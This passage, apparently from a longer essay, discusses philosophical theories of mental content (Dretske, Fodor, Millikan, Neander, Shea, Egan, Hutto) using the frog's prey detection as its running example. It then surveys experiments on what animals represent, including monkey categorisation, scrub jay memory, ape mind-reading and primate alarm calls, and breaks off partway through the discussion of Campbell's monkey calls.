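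They found four main kinds of fibre. One responds to sharp edges, one to moving edges and one to dimming light. A fibre of the fourth kind, which they called a convexity detector, fires when a small dark object enters the part of the scene that the fibre covers, and keeps firing if the object stops there. It does not respond to changes in the lighting or to the straight edge of a large dark shape. When the researchers waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye, a convexity detector did not respond. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together.

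Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". They also wrote that the fibres respond best to a dark object that is smaller than the area a fibre covers, enters that area, stops, and then moves about now and then. Both descriptions fit the recordings. "Bug" names what such objects usually are where frogs live, and the longer description covers what they look like. The recordings could not show what the frog does with the signal, because the frogs were lying still.

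The neurobiologist Jörg-Peter Ewert connected the signals to behaviour, working mainly with toads. He moved black cardboard shapes past them at a steady speed. When a thin bar moved lengthwise, like a worm, the toads tried to catch it more often as he made it longer, up to a limit. When the bar moved broadside, lengthening it reduced their attempts. They hunted small squares but avoided large ones.

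Later researchers found no type of cell in the eye that responds only to prey. Ewert and his colleagues found cells that come much closer to doing so, called T5.2 cells, in a part of the midbrain called the optic tectum. They recorded one of these cells in a toad that was free to move. When a bar 20 mm long and 2.5 mm wide passed by lengthwise, the cell fired a burst just before the toad turned towards the bar. When the same bar passed broadside, the cell hardly fired and the toad did not turn. After the researchers damaged a neighbouring area that normally inhibits such cells, the cell fired strongly at the broadside bar and the toad turned to hunt it.

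### What would count as a mistake?

Philosophers usually simplify all this by supposing that a frog has a single internal state, *R*, that makes it snap at a particular place. They have proposed several things that *R* might mean, which differ in when they make the frog wrong. Suppose that we throw the frog two pellets, one made of lead and one made of something nourishing:

| What *R* might mean | Lead pellet | Food pellet | What would count as an error |
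|---|---|---|---|
| There is a fly there | Wrong | Wrong | No fly is there |
| There is frog food there | Wrong | Right | Nothing there would nourish a frog |
| There is a small dark moving thing there | Right | Right | Nothing small, dark and moving is there, as when an electrode sets off *R* |
| This pattern of light is on the retina | Right | Right | The pattern is absent, as when a nerve misfires |
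| Snap there | Obeyed | Obeyed | The frog does not snap, or snaps somewhere else |

For toads, the experiments count against two of these candidates. "Small dark moving thing" is too broad, because it also describes a bar travelling broadside. The pattern on the retina is a worse candidate, because toads respond to the real size of their prey, and a small insect nearby can cast an image the same size as a larger one further off. Cells in the tectum also respond to real size when the toad is free to move, whereas cells in the retina respond to the size of the image. No single pattern of light therefore corresponds to the state that makes a toad hunt. Someone could still propose a long list of patterns joined by "or", but this raises another difficulty.

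### Information and the disjunction problem

In the early 1980s the philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain meaning by starting from information. Smoke carries information about fire because the two go together, and *R* carries information about flies for the same reason. In the weak sense used by Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, *R* carries information about flies if a fly is more likely to be present when *R* occurs:

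P(fly | *R*) > P(fly)

Dretske's own condition was stricter, but on either version *R* carries information about many things at once, including food, small dark moving things and patterns of light. We might try to choose among them by saying that *R* means whatever it goes with most reliably. But for any two conditions *A* and *B*,

P(*A* or *B* | *R*) ≥ P(*A* | *R*)

This rule faces the disjunction problem. Suppose that out of every 100 occurrences of *R*, a fly causes 90, a pellet causes 8 and a misfiring nerve causes 2. The probability of a fly given *R* is then 0.90, but the probability of a fly or a pellet is 0.98. The rule therefore implies that *R* means "fly or pellet", so the frog can't be mistaken when it snaps at a pellet, just as Bennett's fly-catching animal couldn't be mistaken if it always thought "fly or bark".

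Dretske first suggested that a state means whatever causes it during a period of learning, and that mistakes become possible once that period is over. This does not help much with frogs and toads, because although toads can learn about prey, they already distinguish worm-like bars from other bars soon after they stop being tadpoles.

Jerry Fodor proposed a different condition. He could say that pellets cause *R* only because flies do, while flies would still cause *R* even if pellets did not. *R* would then mean "fly", and snapping at a pellet would be a mistake. But the frog snaps at flies and pellets alike because both look like small dark moving things. If its eye stopped responding to such things, neither would cause *R*. Fodor's condition therefore seems to favour "small dark moving thing" as the meaning, which makes the snap at the pellet correct.

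Dretske later added the idea of function. A fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much fuel is in the tank. It keeps that function even when it is stuck, so it can be wrong. If *R* has the function of indicating flies, it can be wrong in the same way. People give gauges their functions, but an animal's internal states would have to get theirs from learning or natural selection.

### Can natural selection choose?

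Teleosemantic theories, on which a state's biological or learned function determines what it represents, have not produced an agreed answer about the frog. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, notes that different philosophers have defended "fly", "frog food" and "small dark moving thing".

Fodor argued in 1990 that natural selection could never determine whether a frog represents flies or small dark moving things. Suppose that in the ponds where frogs evolved, all flies were small dark moving things and vice versa. Then the frogs that caught flies were the same frogs that caught small dark moving things, and they left the same number of offspring under either description.

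Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and that two properties can always occur together without having the same effects. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober had illustrated this with a child's toy in which balls fall through holes of different sizes. If all the smallest balls are green, only green balls reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small. Similarly, flies keep a frog alive because they are nutritious, not because they are small and black.

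This answers Fodor's claim that selection cannot distinguish the two properties. But a fly's appearance also mattered to the frog's survival, because the eye responded to it. In a discussion of *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a post on the Brains blog, the philosopher Ken Aizawa objects that the frog's eye may help it catch flies by representing moving black dots. On this account, snapping at dots is worthwhile because the dots are usually flies. The appearance of flies caused ancestral frogs to snap, and the nutrition in flies caused the habit to spread. A theory still has to explain which of these facts fixes the content of *R*, and why.

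Ruth Millikan asks what must be true of the world for the systems that use *R*, such as the tongue and the stomach, to do their jobs in the way that helped the frog's ancestors. There must be something the frog can digest where the tongue lands. On her theory, *R* therefore means that there is frog food there, even though the frog cannot tell food from a lead pellet.

Paul Pietroski invented a story to show what is odd about theories like Millikan's. Imaginary creatures called kimus are attracted to red light, so at dusk they climb hills towards the red sun. This keeps them away from the snorfs, predators that hunt only in the valleys. On a theory like Millikan's, a kimu that sees red represents something like "no snorfs that way", even though no living kimu has ever met a snorf or would recognize one. Pietroski finds this conclusion absurd, but Shea accepts it. Shea thinks it seems absurd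 only because we imagine that kimus consciously experience red, and that our intuitions are little help with creatures too simple for that.

Karen Neander instead bases the content on appearance. She holds that a sensory state represents what the sensory system has the function of responding to, which must be something the animal can distinguish. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the resulting content as roughly "This is a small dark moving thing". Drawing on research like Ewert's, Neander proposed a more precise content for the toad, a moving worm-like stimulus at a certain location. When a healthy toad snaps at a piece of cardboard, its visual system is working properly, and Neander's account fits this because it doesn't count the response as an error.

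Shea thinks that contents like "little black moving thing" explain too little. If a toad moves to a place full of little black moving things that are not flies, it will do badly, and he would explain this by saying that it keeps misrepresenting what is in front of it. Neander can say instead that the toad represents the little black things correctly, but that in this place they are not food. Her explanation needs an extra fact about the place, but it also lets us predict which objects will fool the toad, and the content "food" does not.

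### Describing and directing at once

Millikan also questioned whether *R* is the kind of state that a "that" clause can report. A belief describes how things are, and a desire or an intention directs how they are to be. If we say that the frog believes that there is food in front of it, we treat *R* as a description and need something else, such as a desire to eat, to explain the snap. But *R* leads directly to the snap. Millikan held that it both describes and directs, and she called such states pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that has a head at each end.

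Shea separates the two roles by asking what explains an animal's success. A state describes a condition if the animal succeeds because that condition already holds or is about to. It directs a condition if the animal succeeds because the state brings the condition about. The honeybee's dance does both, since it helps the hive by matching the nectar's location and by sending other bees there. A command to raise an arm can also do both. It makes the arm go up, and it signals to the leg and trunk muscles that the arm is about to rise, so they start adjusting the person's balance before it moves.

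In English, we have to choose between "There is food there" and "Snap there!" Joining them with "and" attributes too much to the frog, because the statement and the instruction remain separate. A person who has just eaten can accept that there is food on the table and refuse the invitation to eat it. Nothing suggests that *R* has one part for the food and another for the snap. On Millikan's view, separate descriptions and instructions are a later and more demanding achievement, because an animal that has them must also be able to combine them to act. "Dinner is ready" comes closer, since a parent who shouts it up the stairs is both informing the children and summoning them, but a child can still believe it and stay upstairs.

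Recordings from toads give Millikan some support. T5.2 cells respond very weakly to prey when the toad is full or in mating season, which is easier to explain if the cells help to start a hunt as well as report what is there. But *R* is a simplified translation. According to *Behavior-Correlated Properties of Tectal Neurons in Freely Moving Toads*, T5.2 cells fire before the toad turns or snaps but fall silent during the snap. If their activity gives an instruction, it may be closer to "get that" than to "snap there".

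### Something flyish

Shea's own theory combines the history of a behaviour with how it works now. He begins with what the frog's mechanism achieves. It catches flies reliably, from different starting positions and despite disturbances, and it exists today because catching flies helped earlier frogs survive. He calls such an outcome a task function. Next he looks at the process inside the frog, where *R* correlates with a fly being at a certain place and makes the tongue strike there. Finally, he asks which of the many things that correlate with *R* most directly explains the frog's success.

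This last step rules out the pattern on the retina and the small dark moving thing as what *R* represents. Both correlate with *R*, perhaps more reliably than flies do, but they explain why the frog gets fed only if we add that they usually indicate a fly. The correlation between *R* and flies explains it without that addition. Shea also rules out "something worth eating", because frogs have other mechanisms for other prey, and giving them all the same content would hide the differences between them. Different cells represent flies in different places, since each makes the tongue strike in a different direction.

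Even so, Shea does not settle on a single English word for what *R* represents. "Fly" and "flying nutritious object" explain the frog's success equally well, and biologists could draw the boundaries of "fly" in several ways. He therefore says that *R* represents something "flyish" at a certain place, and that our words are more precise than the content they report. He leaves open whether *R* has several equally correct contents or one that English can only approximate. Dennett would presumably prefer the first option, and Beck the second.

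A frog that snaps at a lead pellet is wrong whether *R* means "fly" or "flying nutritious object", since the pellet is neither. If it snaps at a food pellet, it is wrong on the first meaning and right on the second. Shea thinks we should expect this. The frog's mechanism has few parts and one use, and nothing in it depends on the difference between a fly and a flying nutritious object.

### Is there a right answer to find?

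In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett imagines frogs that scientists have rescued from extinction and put in a zoo with no flies. The frogs thrive on food pellets that the keepers launch past them. Frogs that are better at spotting pellets eat more and leave more offspring, so after enough generations selection has clearly favoured detecting pellets. Dennett thinks it would be a mistake to ask exactly when the frogs' eyes stopped being fly detectors and became pellet detectors. The function itself is indeterminate for a time, and a theory that derives content from function cannot make the content any more definite.

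Shea's theory can accommodate much of this. A behaviour can get its function from natural selection, from learning, or from helping an individual animal stay alive, and Shea allows that these sources may support different contents. For the first frogs born in the zoo, natural selection supports the content "fly", while their own survival supports "pellet". But this makes the content relative to the source of function, which is close to what Dennett was arguing.

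In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan goes further and argues that the interests of the person explaining the frog determine the content. On this view, a scientist who studies the frog's place in its environment is likely to choose "fly", while one who studies how its visual system works might prefer "small dark moving thing". "Food" suits someone who wants to know how the mechanism keeps the frog alive.

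Egan thinks Shea relies on such interests without admitting it. Flies, nutritious flying objects and small dark moving things all cause *R*, and all three facts are objective. Shea picks one of these causes because it gives the most direct explanation of how frogs get fed. Egan objects that people want explanations to be direct, but that this directness doesn't reflect any difference in the frog or its surroundings.

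Shea maintains that what explains what is an objective matter, and that other sciences assume this too. His case is stronger than Egan allows on one point. Nobody chose to make feeding the reason the frog's mechanism exists, so it isn't arbitrary to ask how the mechanism feeds the frog. But the mechanism does other things worth explaining, such as responding to some shapes and ignoring others. Shea needs a reason why content should belong only to the explanation of success, and he can't get one from the facts about frogs.

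Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of a 2025 book, extends this into a general view of the mind. Egan accepts that the brain contains real structures that do what scientists say representations do, but holds that no special relation ties such a structure to the thing it represents. The same kind of structure could have had another content or none. Assigning it a content adds what Egan calls a gloss, an informal description that helps people connect the workings of the brain with the ability they set out to explain. On this view, the frog that snaps at lead has made a mistake only relative to a gloss. The full explanation mentions the structures, what they respond to in the frog's normal surroundings, and what they cause.

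A reader of the precis objected that calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" already interprets it. Egan replied that scientists do start from abilities described in such terms, but their explanations need not use them. Orlandi (2026) makes a more serious objection in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*. If we cannot say exactly what the toad's cells represent, it does not follow that they represent nothing, or that what they represent depends on our interests. Neither conclusion follows even if the same kind of state could have represented something else in another animal. The same pressure gauge can measure altitude in an aircraft and air pressure in a tyre, and it really does measure something in both cases.

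Orlandi's objection weakens the inference that if a frog's representation has no exact content, it has no content apart from our interests. The objection does not refute Egan's more modest claim that scientists choose among the remaining candidates according to what they want to explain. Someone who accepts Shea's "flyish" can agree with that claim. We may choose between the words "fly" and "flying nutritious object" to suit our purposes, but the facts about frogs still rule out "cloud" and "heron".

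### Aiming without saying

*Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues that if accounts like Egan's are correct, we have reason to conclude that some forms of cognition have no content. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin had defended this conclusion in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013). They pointed out that the number of rings in a tree varies with its age, but the rings have no content that could be true or false. If information is only one thing varying with another, it does not gain such content when organisms evolve to use it.

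Hutto (2013), in *Why believe in contentless beliefs?*, distinguishes being directed at something from representing it as being a certain way. Malcolm's dog is directed at the cat. Hutto asks what the dog's mistake would be if it had instead chased a squirrel up the tree and the squirrel had slipped away. The dog might wrongly think that the squirrel was still there, that the squirrel was a cat and was still there, or only that something worth chasing was there. Hutto sees no principled way to choose among these, and concludes that the dog's attitude has a target but no content that could be true or false. He thinks such content comes with language.

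The same treatment suits the frog well. Its snap is aimed at flies because catching flies is what this behaviour was for in its ancestors. When the frog swallows a lead pellet, the behaviour fails, but the frog has not had a false thought. Hutto therefore doesn't have to decide whether the frog thinks of its target as "fly" or "food", since it does not think of it in any way.

Hutto and Shea disagree partly over the word "content". Hutto reserves it for states that present a thing in one way rather than another. Shea sets such ways of presenting things aside and, for simple systems, uses "content" to mean only the condition under which behaviour succeeds. But Shea also thinks the frog's success or failure shows that it was right or wrong about something at a distance, and Hutto denies this. To decide between them, we need to know what we gain by saying that the frog was wrong as well as that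 its snap failed.

### Magnets and thermostats

Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes down towards the north, so bacteria that swim along it move away from surface water, which has too much oxygen for them. If someone moves them to the southern hemisphere, or holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and may die. Dretske discussed these bacteria in 1986, and they raise the same question as the frog. If the magnet's position means "less oxygen that way", the bacterium has made a mistake, but if it means "magnetic north is that way", the bacterium was right and north was no longer the direction of less oxygen.

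Neither report seems to add anything here. Once we know that the magnet turns the bacterium and that the bacterium swims the way it points, we can predict everything it will do, in either hemisphere and near any magnet. Shea concludes that these bacteria have no representations, and that neither do plant roots that grow towards water. A root responds to the wetness of the soil it touches, and we can explain its growth completely without mentioning anything further away. For the same reason, Bennett does not ascribe a belief about food to a sea creature that simply reacts to one chemical.

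Shea thinks talk of content starts to be useful when several different signals lead to the same result because they all correlate with the same distant fact. He imagines a thermostat with two sensors, one for the room's temperature and one for sunlight, which will soon warm the room. The thermostat can open an air vent or adjust a radiator. By his definition it has states with content, because its designers made it to keep the room at a steady temperature and it uses both sensors to do so. But he admits that this hardly helps us explain the thermostat, since a few lines listing what each sensor does to the vent and the radiator would leave out almost nothing.

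The list for a toad would be much longer, because it would have to include near and far insects, bars of many lengths moving in any direction, and different movements for turning, approaching and snapping. A toad that sees prey behind a fence will also walk round the end of the fence to reach it. These episodes meet Bennett's unity condition, since only food connects them. We can state that connection by saying that the toad represents prey, and we could state much of it by saying, with Hutto, that the toad is directed at prey. We could not do so by describing each response separately.

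Learning might narrow the content further. Dretske argued that if an animal can keep learning new signs of the same thing, its state can't mean any fixed list of signs. Toads that repeatedly get mealworms from an experimenter's hand come to treat the moving hand itself as prey. A hand looks nothing like a worm, and for these toads the obvious link between the two is food. But the training also makes toads less selective, so they hunt other large moving objects too. They may have learned that hands bring food, or they may just have become less selective about size.

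## How precisely can experiments show what an animal represents?

To find out whether a toad that hunts its keeper's hand has learned about hands or only become less selective, we need a test for which the two explanations predict different behavior. Watching it hunt the hand again won't help, because it would do that in either case. If the hand kept appearing without a mealworm, a toad that had learned about hands should lose interest in them before it lost interest in other large moving objects, whereas one that had only become less selective should treat hands and those other objects alike.

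In much research on what animals represent, researchers find two contents that fit everything the animal has done so far, then devise a test on which the two predict different behaviour. Wang (2026), in *How monkeys carve up the visual world*, gives a simple example. Suppose a monkey earns a reward for putting a picture of a flamingo in one group and a picture of a tuna in another. It may be separating birds from fish, or things that fly from things that swim. If we then show it a penguin, it will put the picture with the flamingo under the first rule and with the tuna under the second. But this test can't show whether the monkey is really separating pink things from grey ones. We would need another picture to test that, perhaps of a grey heron.

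Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, argues that tests like these should decide between rival explanations. Many researchers follow Morgan's canon, preferring whichever explanation credits the animal with less mental sophistication. Bennett thinks the canon may be good advice about what to expect, since most minds on this planet are fairly simple, but that it can't replace testing.

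### Pictures of people

In 1976 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein and his colleagues trained pigeons to peck at a key when a slide showed a tree. The birds could then sort slides they had never seen. They recognised distant trees and parts of trees, and distinguished them from similar-looking things such as celery or a vine climbing a wall.

Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, disagree with the many people who took this as proof that pigeons have the concept of a tree. Somebody who knows nothing about cars can learn to pick out distributors, the parts that send current to the spark plugs in older engines, by their shape, without recognising them *as* distributors. Somebody who knows what distributors do could also identify one with an unusual shape, and might reject a dummy that looked right. Herrnstein's slides included nothing comparable, such as a convincing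 model of a tree.

In 1988 the psychologists D'Amato and Van Sant ran a similar experiment on capuchin monkeys, using slides with and without people. *Contextual Congruency Effect in Natural Scene Categorization* notes that the monkeys sorted new slides well if they had trained on a large enough set. D'Amato and Van Sant found that several of the slides the monkeys wrongly sorted with the people contained a reddish patch, such as a piece of watermelon or a dead flamingo in another animal's mouth. "Person" and "reddish patch" fit the monkeys' sorting of most slides equally well, but only "reddish patch" fits their mistake with the watermelon.

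The mistakes show that the monkeys used colour, but not what they used it for. People sometimes mistake a coat on a chair for a person because the coat has some of the features by which they recognise people. Red patches might fool a capuchin with a concept of a person in the same way. Allen and Hauser say that D'Amato and Van Sant admitted they could not tell a monkey with such a concept from one that responded to new slides according to how much they resembled the old ones.

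A much larger experiment by Han Zhang, Gouki Okazawa and colleagues (2026) has since ruled out some of the simpler explanations. They gave three monkeys more than ten sorting tasks, over about 315,000 trials. For each task, they typically trained the monkeys on 90 to 120 pictures and tested them on as many new ones. The monkeys learned common categories, such as animate and inanimate things, within two or three days, and could apply them to kinds of object they had not seen in training. Control tests showed that they were not relying on a single cue such as colour or fur. When the researchers assigned objects to two groups at random, the monkeys learned more slowly and did poorly with new pictures. They also failed to generalise when the task was to separate Eastern from Western objects, or fire-related objects from water-related ones.

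So the monkeys were not memorising pictures, and "red" does not describe what they had learned. "Animate" may not describe it either. Wang asks whether they understand what it means to be alive or have only learned how living things tend to look. Their choices most resembled those of artificial neural networks trained only on images, which suggests that visual patterns might be enough to make them. To find out, researchers would have to train monkeys on pictures and then test them on things whose looks are misleading, such as an insect that resembles a twig.

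### Worms, peanuts and the passage of time

Scrub jays return for food they have hidden, so an experimenter can change one fact about the food and see whether the bird takes it into account. In *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays*, Clayton and Dickinson (1998) let jays hide peanuts in one half of a tray of sand and wax worms, which they prefer, in the other half. The birds hid one food, waited 120 hours, hid the other, and returned to the tray four hours later, when the worms had been in the sand for either 4 or 124 hours. One group of jays had already learned that worms are rotten after 124 hours. For the test, the experimenters removed all the food and put in fresh sand, so the birds had to rely on memory rather than sight or smell.

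After 4 hours, four of the five birds in this group searched the worm side first. After 124 hours, all five searched the peanut side first. In a second group, the experimenters had always replaced the old worms with fresh ones, and every bird searched the worm side first after both delays. The first group had therefore not simply forgotten where the older worms were.

The jays must have remembered more than where the worms were, but the test on its own leaves two ways of stating what more they remembered. Whenever the worms were old, the jays had also hidden them before the peanuts. A later experiment used a different schedule, in which the birds hid both foods one after the other and then waited. The table shows where a jay that knows about rotting worms should look on each account:

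| What the jay remembers about the worms | 1998: hidden 4 hours ago, after the peanuts | 1998: hidden 124 hours ago, before the peanuts | Later schedule: hidden 76 hours ago, just after the nuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where they are | Worms | Worms | Worms |
| Where they are, and that they came before the nuts | Worms | Nuts | Worms |
| Where they are, and that they have been there a long time | Worms | Nuts | Nuts |

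The jays' training already counted against the second account. When they first learned that worms rot, they had hidden the two foods in quick succession and in varying order, so they could tell whether the worms would be good only from the length of the wait. According to *Time in mind*, follow-up experiments also ruled out the explanation that the jays were relying on how familiar each part of the tray seemed.

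Psychologists call the memory of particular events in one's own past "episodic". Endel Tulving, who introduced the term, came to think that such memory involves consciously reliving the event. Clayton and Dickinson said that no behavior would obviously reveal such an experience in an animal without language, so they claimed only that the jays' memory, which combines what the bird hid, where and when, was "episodic-like". This term leaves open whether the jays consciously experience anything when they remember.

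A jay that seems to remember when it hid worms might remember that it did so about five days ago, or only that it was a long time ago, or it might just expect the worms to be bad by now. In a further experiment in 2003, Clayton, Yu and Dickinson let jays discover, after hiding their food, that it was spoiling sooner than the birds had expected. The jays then changed where they searched for the rest. A jay that had stored a fixed instruction with each item, such as "leave this after so many days", could not have done that.

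Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025), in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, used the later schedule in the table and added two trays that the birds had never been able to use. With only two trays, a jay that avoids the worms has to go to the nuts, whether or not it remembers them. With four, a jay that had forgotten should search them all. Only four of eleven jays completed the experiment, mostly because the others would not hide both foods in the trays. After the short wait, all four went first to the worm tray. After 76 hours, one went first to the nuts, one to the worms and two to the unused trays. Over the whole session the birds searched the nut tray more than the worm tray after the long wait, but with so few birds this could easily have been chance. The clearest result was that precise pokes of the beak, as opposed to broad swipes, favoured the worm tray after the short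 wait. The experiment is better designed than the original, but its results add only a little support.

Failures are harder to interpret. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task* reports that chimpanzees found rewards by associating them with places, and did not take time into account as the jays had. Boyle and Brown (2024), in *Why might animals remember?*, warn that we can infer that an animal lacks a capacity only if it fails a task in which it would surely have used that capacity. For example, gibbons once did worse than other apes at picking up a stick to pull in food, and so seemed not to understand causes. But gibbons live in trees, and their hands make it awkward to lift things off the ground. When the experimenter put the objects at shoulder height, the gibbons did as well as the other apes.

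### What another animal can see

When another bird has watched a scrub jay hide food, the jay will sometimes move the food after the other bird leaves. The jay may be thinking about what the other bird saw. *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’* offers a simpler explanation, based on a computer simulation, in which being near another bird and failing to find food both cause stress, and stress makes jays hide more food. If so, jays should also hide more food after losing some to a thief. *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress* describes an experiment whose results contradicted this prediction.

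Researchers have argued about chimpanzees for longer. Low-ranking chimpanzees seldom take food in front of dominant ones, and in 2000 Brian Hare, Josep Call, Michael Tomasello and a colleague used this in an experiment. They put one piece of food in the open and another behind a barrier, where only the subordinate could see it, and gave the subordinate a short head start. Subordinates went for the hidden piece more often, but not when the barrier was transparent. A year later the same researchers varied whether the dominant had watched them hide the food. Subordinates took more food when the dominant hadn't watched, and also when the researchers replaced a dominant that had watched with one that hadn't.

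The psychologist Daniel Povinelli objected that a subordinate could do all this without any idea of seeing. It might have learned that dominants go after food when nothing stands between the food and their eyes. Researchers call this the "logical problem", because it seems to arise whatever test they try. A chimpanzee that thinks "he can see it" must base that thought on something observable, such as the direction of the dominant's gaze. Another chimpanzee could predict what the dominant will do directly from the same observation, and the two would act alike. Bennett similarly said that an animal we credit with the thought "This will stop him seeing it" might be thinking only that this will put an object between him and it.

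Tests of belief try to separate what someone believes from what is in view. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed apes films while a camera tracked their eyes. In one film, a man saw a figure in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. The figure left while the man was away. When he returned to look for it, 20 of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack looked first at the one where he would wrongly expect the figure to be. In a second film, about a stolen stone and two boxes, 17 of 22 did the same. The apes had seen the figure or stone leave, so they weren't looking where they themselves expected to find it. But they might have been following a rule that people search where a thing was when they last faced it. Similar tests with human infants have often failed to replicate, which is another reason for caution.

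In 2019 Kano, Krupenye and others tried to prevent the apes from relying on such a rule. They gave the apes a new kind of barrier that looked solid from a distance. For one group it was solid, while the other group found that they could see through it from close up. Both groups then watched the same film, in which a man stood behind a barrier of this kind while somebody moved the object he wanted. Only the apes whose barrier had been solid expected him to search in the wrong place, so they must have drawn on their own experience of the barrier. The philosopher Robert Lurz had already argued, against an earlier proposal of this type, that an ape can learn from its own experience that a barrier blocks lines of gaze, and then apply this to others, without thinking about seeing.

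Lurz proposed a test meant to avoid the problem altogether. A dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee learn that yellow bananas are real and orange ones are fake, and the subordinate sees the dominant ignore the orange ones. The subordinate alone then learns, from toys, that yellow things look orange behind a red transparent screen. In the test, the dominant can see a yellow banana only through such a screen. If the subordinate thinks about how things look to others, it should take the banana, because the dominant will think it is fake. If it tracks only lines of gaze, it should leave the banana alone, because the dominant has a clear line of gaze to it.

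Buckner argues in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* that even this test fails to rule out every rival explanation. The subordinate might have grouped situations by what they lead an animal to do. If it has noticed that a yellow thing behind a red screen prompts the same actions as an orange thing in the open, it can predict that the dominant will ignore the banana. Buckner compares this to a Japanese driver in Germany who sees somebody slow down at a flashing yellow light. The driver realises that this light works like a flashing red one in Japan, and can then predict what other cars will do at junctions.

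Buckner thinks the real disagreement is over whether an animal that can group situations in this way already understands something about minds, and that this depends on what it takes to represent something. We recognise cows by their looks, their mooing and the smell of manure. A horse in a good enough cow costume, with a loudspeaker and some manure, would fool us, so someone could claim that our concept is only of cowish looks, moos and smells. Philosophers call this the problem of distal content. Any state correlates more reliably with the nearby evidence that triggers it than with the more distant thing it is supposed to be about. The frog's pellet raised the same problem. It can't defeat the claim that chimpanzees represent seeing without also defeating the claim that people represent cows.

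Buckner's own solution adapts Dretske's idea about learning. He proposes that an animal represents seeing if it revises the cues it relies on when they fail, and if these revisions make it better at tracking what others see, even if it never does so perfectly. This suggests different experiments. Researchers could test whether chimpanzees learn that a blind rival's gaze is harmless, or whether they can use new cues such as lighting and sound. They could also build an enclosure where a chimpanzee sees the barriers from one place and the food from another, and must combine the two views to work out which food is safe.

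A sceptic could say that this learning only makes chimpanzees better at tracking lines of gaze. Buckner replies that chimpanzees have no use for lines of gaze except as signs of what others see, since a dominant chimpanzee attacks because of what it sees. This reply does not work in every case, such as when chimpanzees choose stones of suitable weight for cracking nuts. They have a separate reason to care about how hard a stone is to lift, so they may represent the effort rather than the weight.

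This appeal to what the animal needs resembles Millikan's argument that the frog represents food. Anyone who sides with Neander about the frog can say that chimpanzees represent lines of gaze, which matter because of what dominants see. So Buckner is right that a cleverer experiment will not end the dispute by itself. His experiments would still be worth doing, because a chimpanzee that learned to ignore a blind rival's gaze would clearly be tracking more than where eyes point.

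In 2025 Luke Townrow and Krupenye reported that three bonobos pointed to hidden food sooner, and more often, when the person helping them had not seen where it was. A rule about which food a rival will take cannot explain this, so anyone who denies that the bonobos represent the helper as not knowing needs a second rule for helpers. Bennett thinks that in such cases we should look for a single content that explains both kinds of behaviour.

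Another 2025 study, by Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues, tested how chimpanzees revise their beliefs. The animals changed their minds about which box held food when they got better evidence for the other box, or when they learned that their original evidence was worthless, for example because a stone had made the rattling noise. This looks like the kind of reflection that Davidson thought required language, but a chimpanzee that only adjusted how likely it took each box to hold food would behave similarly.

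In 2026 Amalia Bastos and Krupenye reported an experiment with Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned to communicate with people using symbols. An experimenter pretended to pour juice into two empty cups and then to empty one of them. Asked where the juice was, Kanzi pointed to the other cup in 68 per cent of trials. To test whether he thought that it really contained juice, the researchers offered him a choice between real and pretend juice, and he took the real juice 14 times out of 18. This result counts against the view that he was thinking "there is juice in this cup". He may have been thinking "there is pretend juice in this cup", or perhaps something simpler, such as "this is the cup that nobody tipped out".

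### "Leopard", "climb" or neither

For a 1980 study in Kenya, Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler played recordings of vervet monkeys' three warning cries from hidden loudspeakers. Vervets on the ground tended to run into trees when they heard a leopard cry, to look up or run into bushes when they heard an eagle cry, and to look down when they heard a snake cry. No predator was about, so the listeners were not reacting to one they had seen. Making the recordings longer or louder made little difference, which suggests that the cries did not just convey how frightened the caller was.

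These results fit "leopard", but they also fit the order "climb". Translating calls as orders is harder when listeners' responses vary with their situation. Vervets already in a tree may respond to an eagle cry by coming down, while vervets on the ground may run into a bush or just look up, and no single order covers all these responses.

Bennett tries to tell apart a caller's possible aims by seeing whether listeners act in various ways on the same information. This method meets a further difficulty with leopard calls, because everything vervets do about a leopard has the same result, that the leopard doesn't eat them. A caller might know only that its companions survive when it calls, and have no thought about what they believe. Bennett says that to rule this out we would need calls about something with many unrelated uses, such as an object that monkeys could eat, shelter under or crack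 nuts with. He sees no hope of ruling it out with calls about predators.

In 1999, Klaus Zuberbühler, Cheney and Seyfarth studied how Diana monkeys, which live in West African forests, respond to each other's alarm calls. A female that hears a leopard growl normally gives her own leopard calls. If she had heard a male's leopard call five minutes earlier, she called much less when she heard the growl. If she had heard his eagle call, she called as usual. A male's leopard call sounds nothing like a growl, so the females were not just getting used to a sound. Their weaker response makes sense if the male's call had already led them to expect a leopard.

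"Eagle" may still be too narrow a translation. In 2019 Julia Fischer and colleagues flew a drone over green monkeys in Senegal, close relatives of vervets not previously known to have an eagle call. The monkeys responded with a cry very like the vervets' eagle call. Either they mistook the drone for a bird of prey, or the cry concerns dangerous things in the air. An earlier study by a team including Fischer, Cheney and Seyfarth found that vervets also give some of the same cries during fights with other monkeys. Such a cry may express a state that the caller can be in for several reasons, with listeners working out the rest from the circumstances, in which case neither "leopard" nor "climb" would be the right translation.

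The linguist Philippe Schlenker and colleagues went further and wrote down exact meanings for the calls of Campbell's monkeys. In the Taï forest of Ivory Coast, which has leopards, males use a call known as "krak" mainly for leopards. On Tiwai Island in Sierra Leone, which has none, they use it for disturbances in general. It could be a difference of dialect. In 2014 Schlenker and colleagues suggested instead that the calls mean the same in both places:

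*krak*: there is a disturbance.

*hok*: there is a disturbance above the ground.

*krak-oo*: there is a weak disturbance.

A monkey that could truthfully have made one of the more specific calls, but says only "krak", lets listeners infer that the others do not apply:

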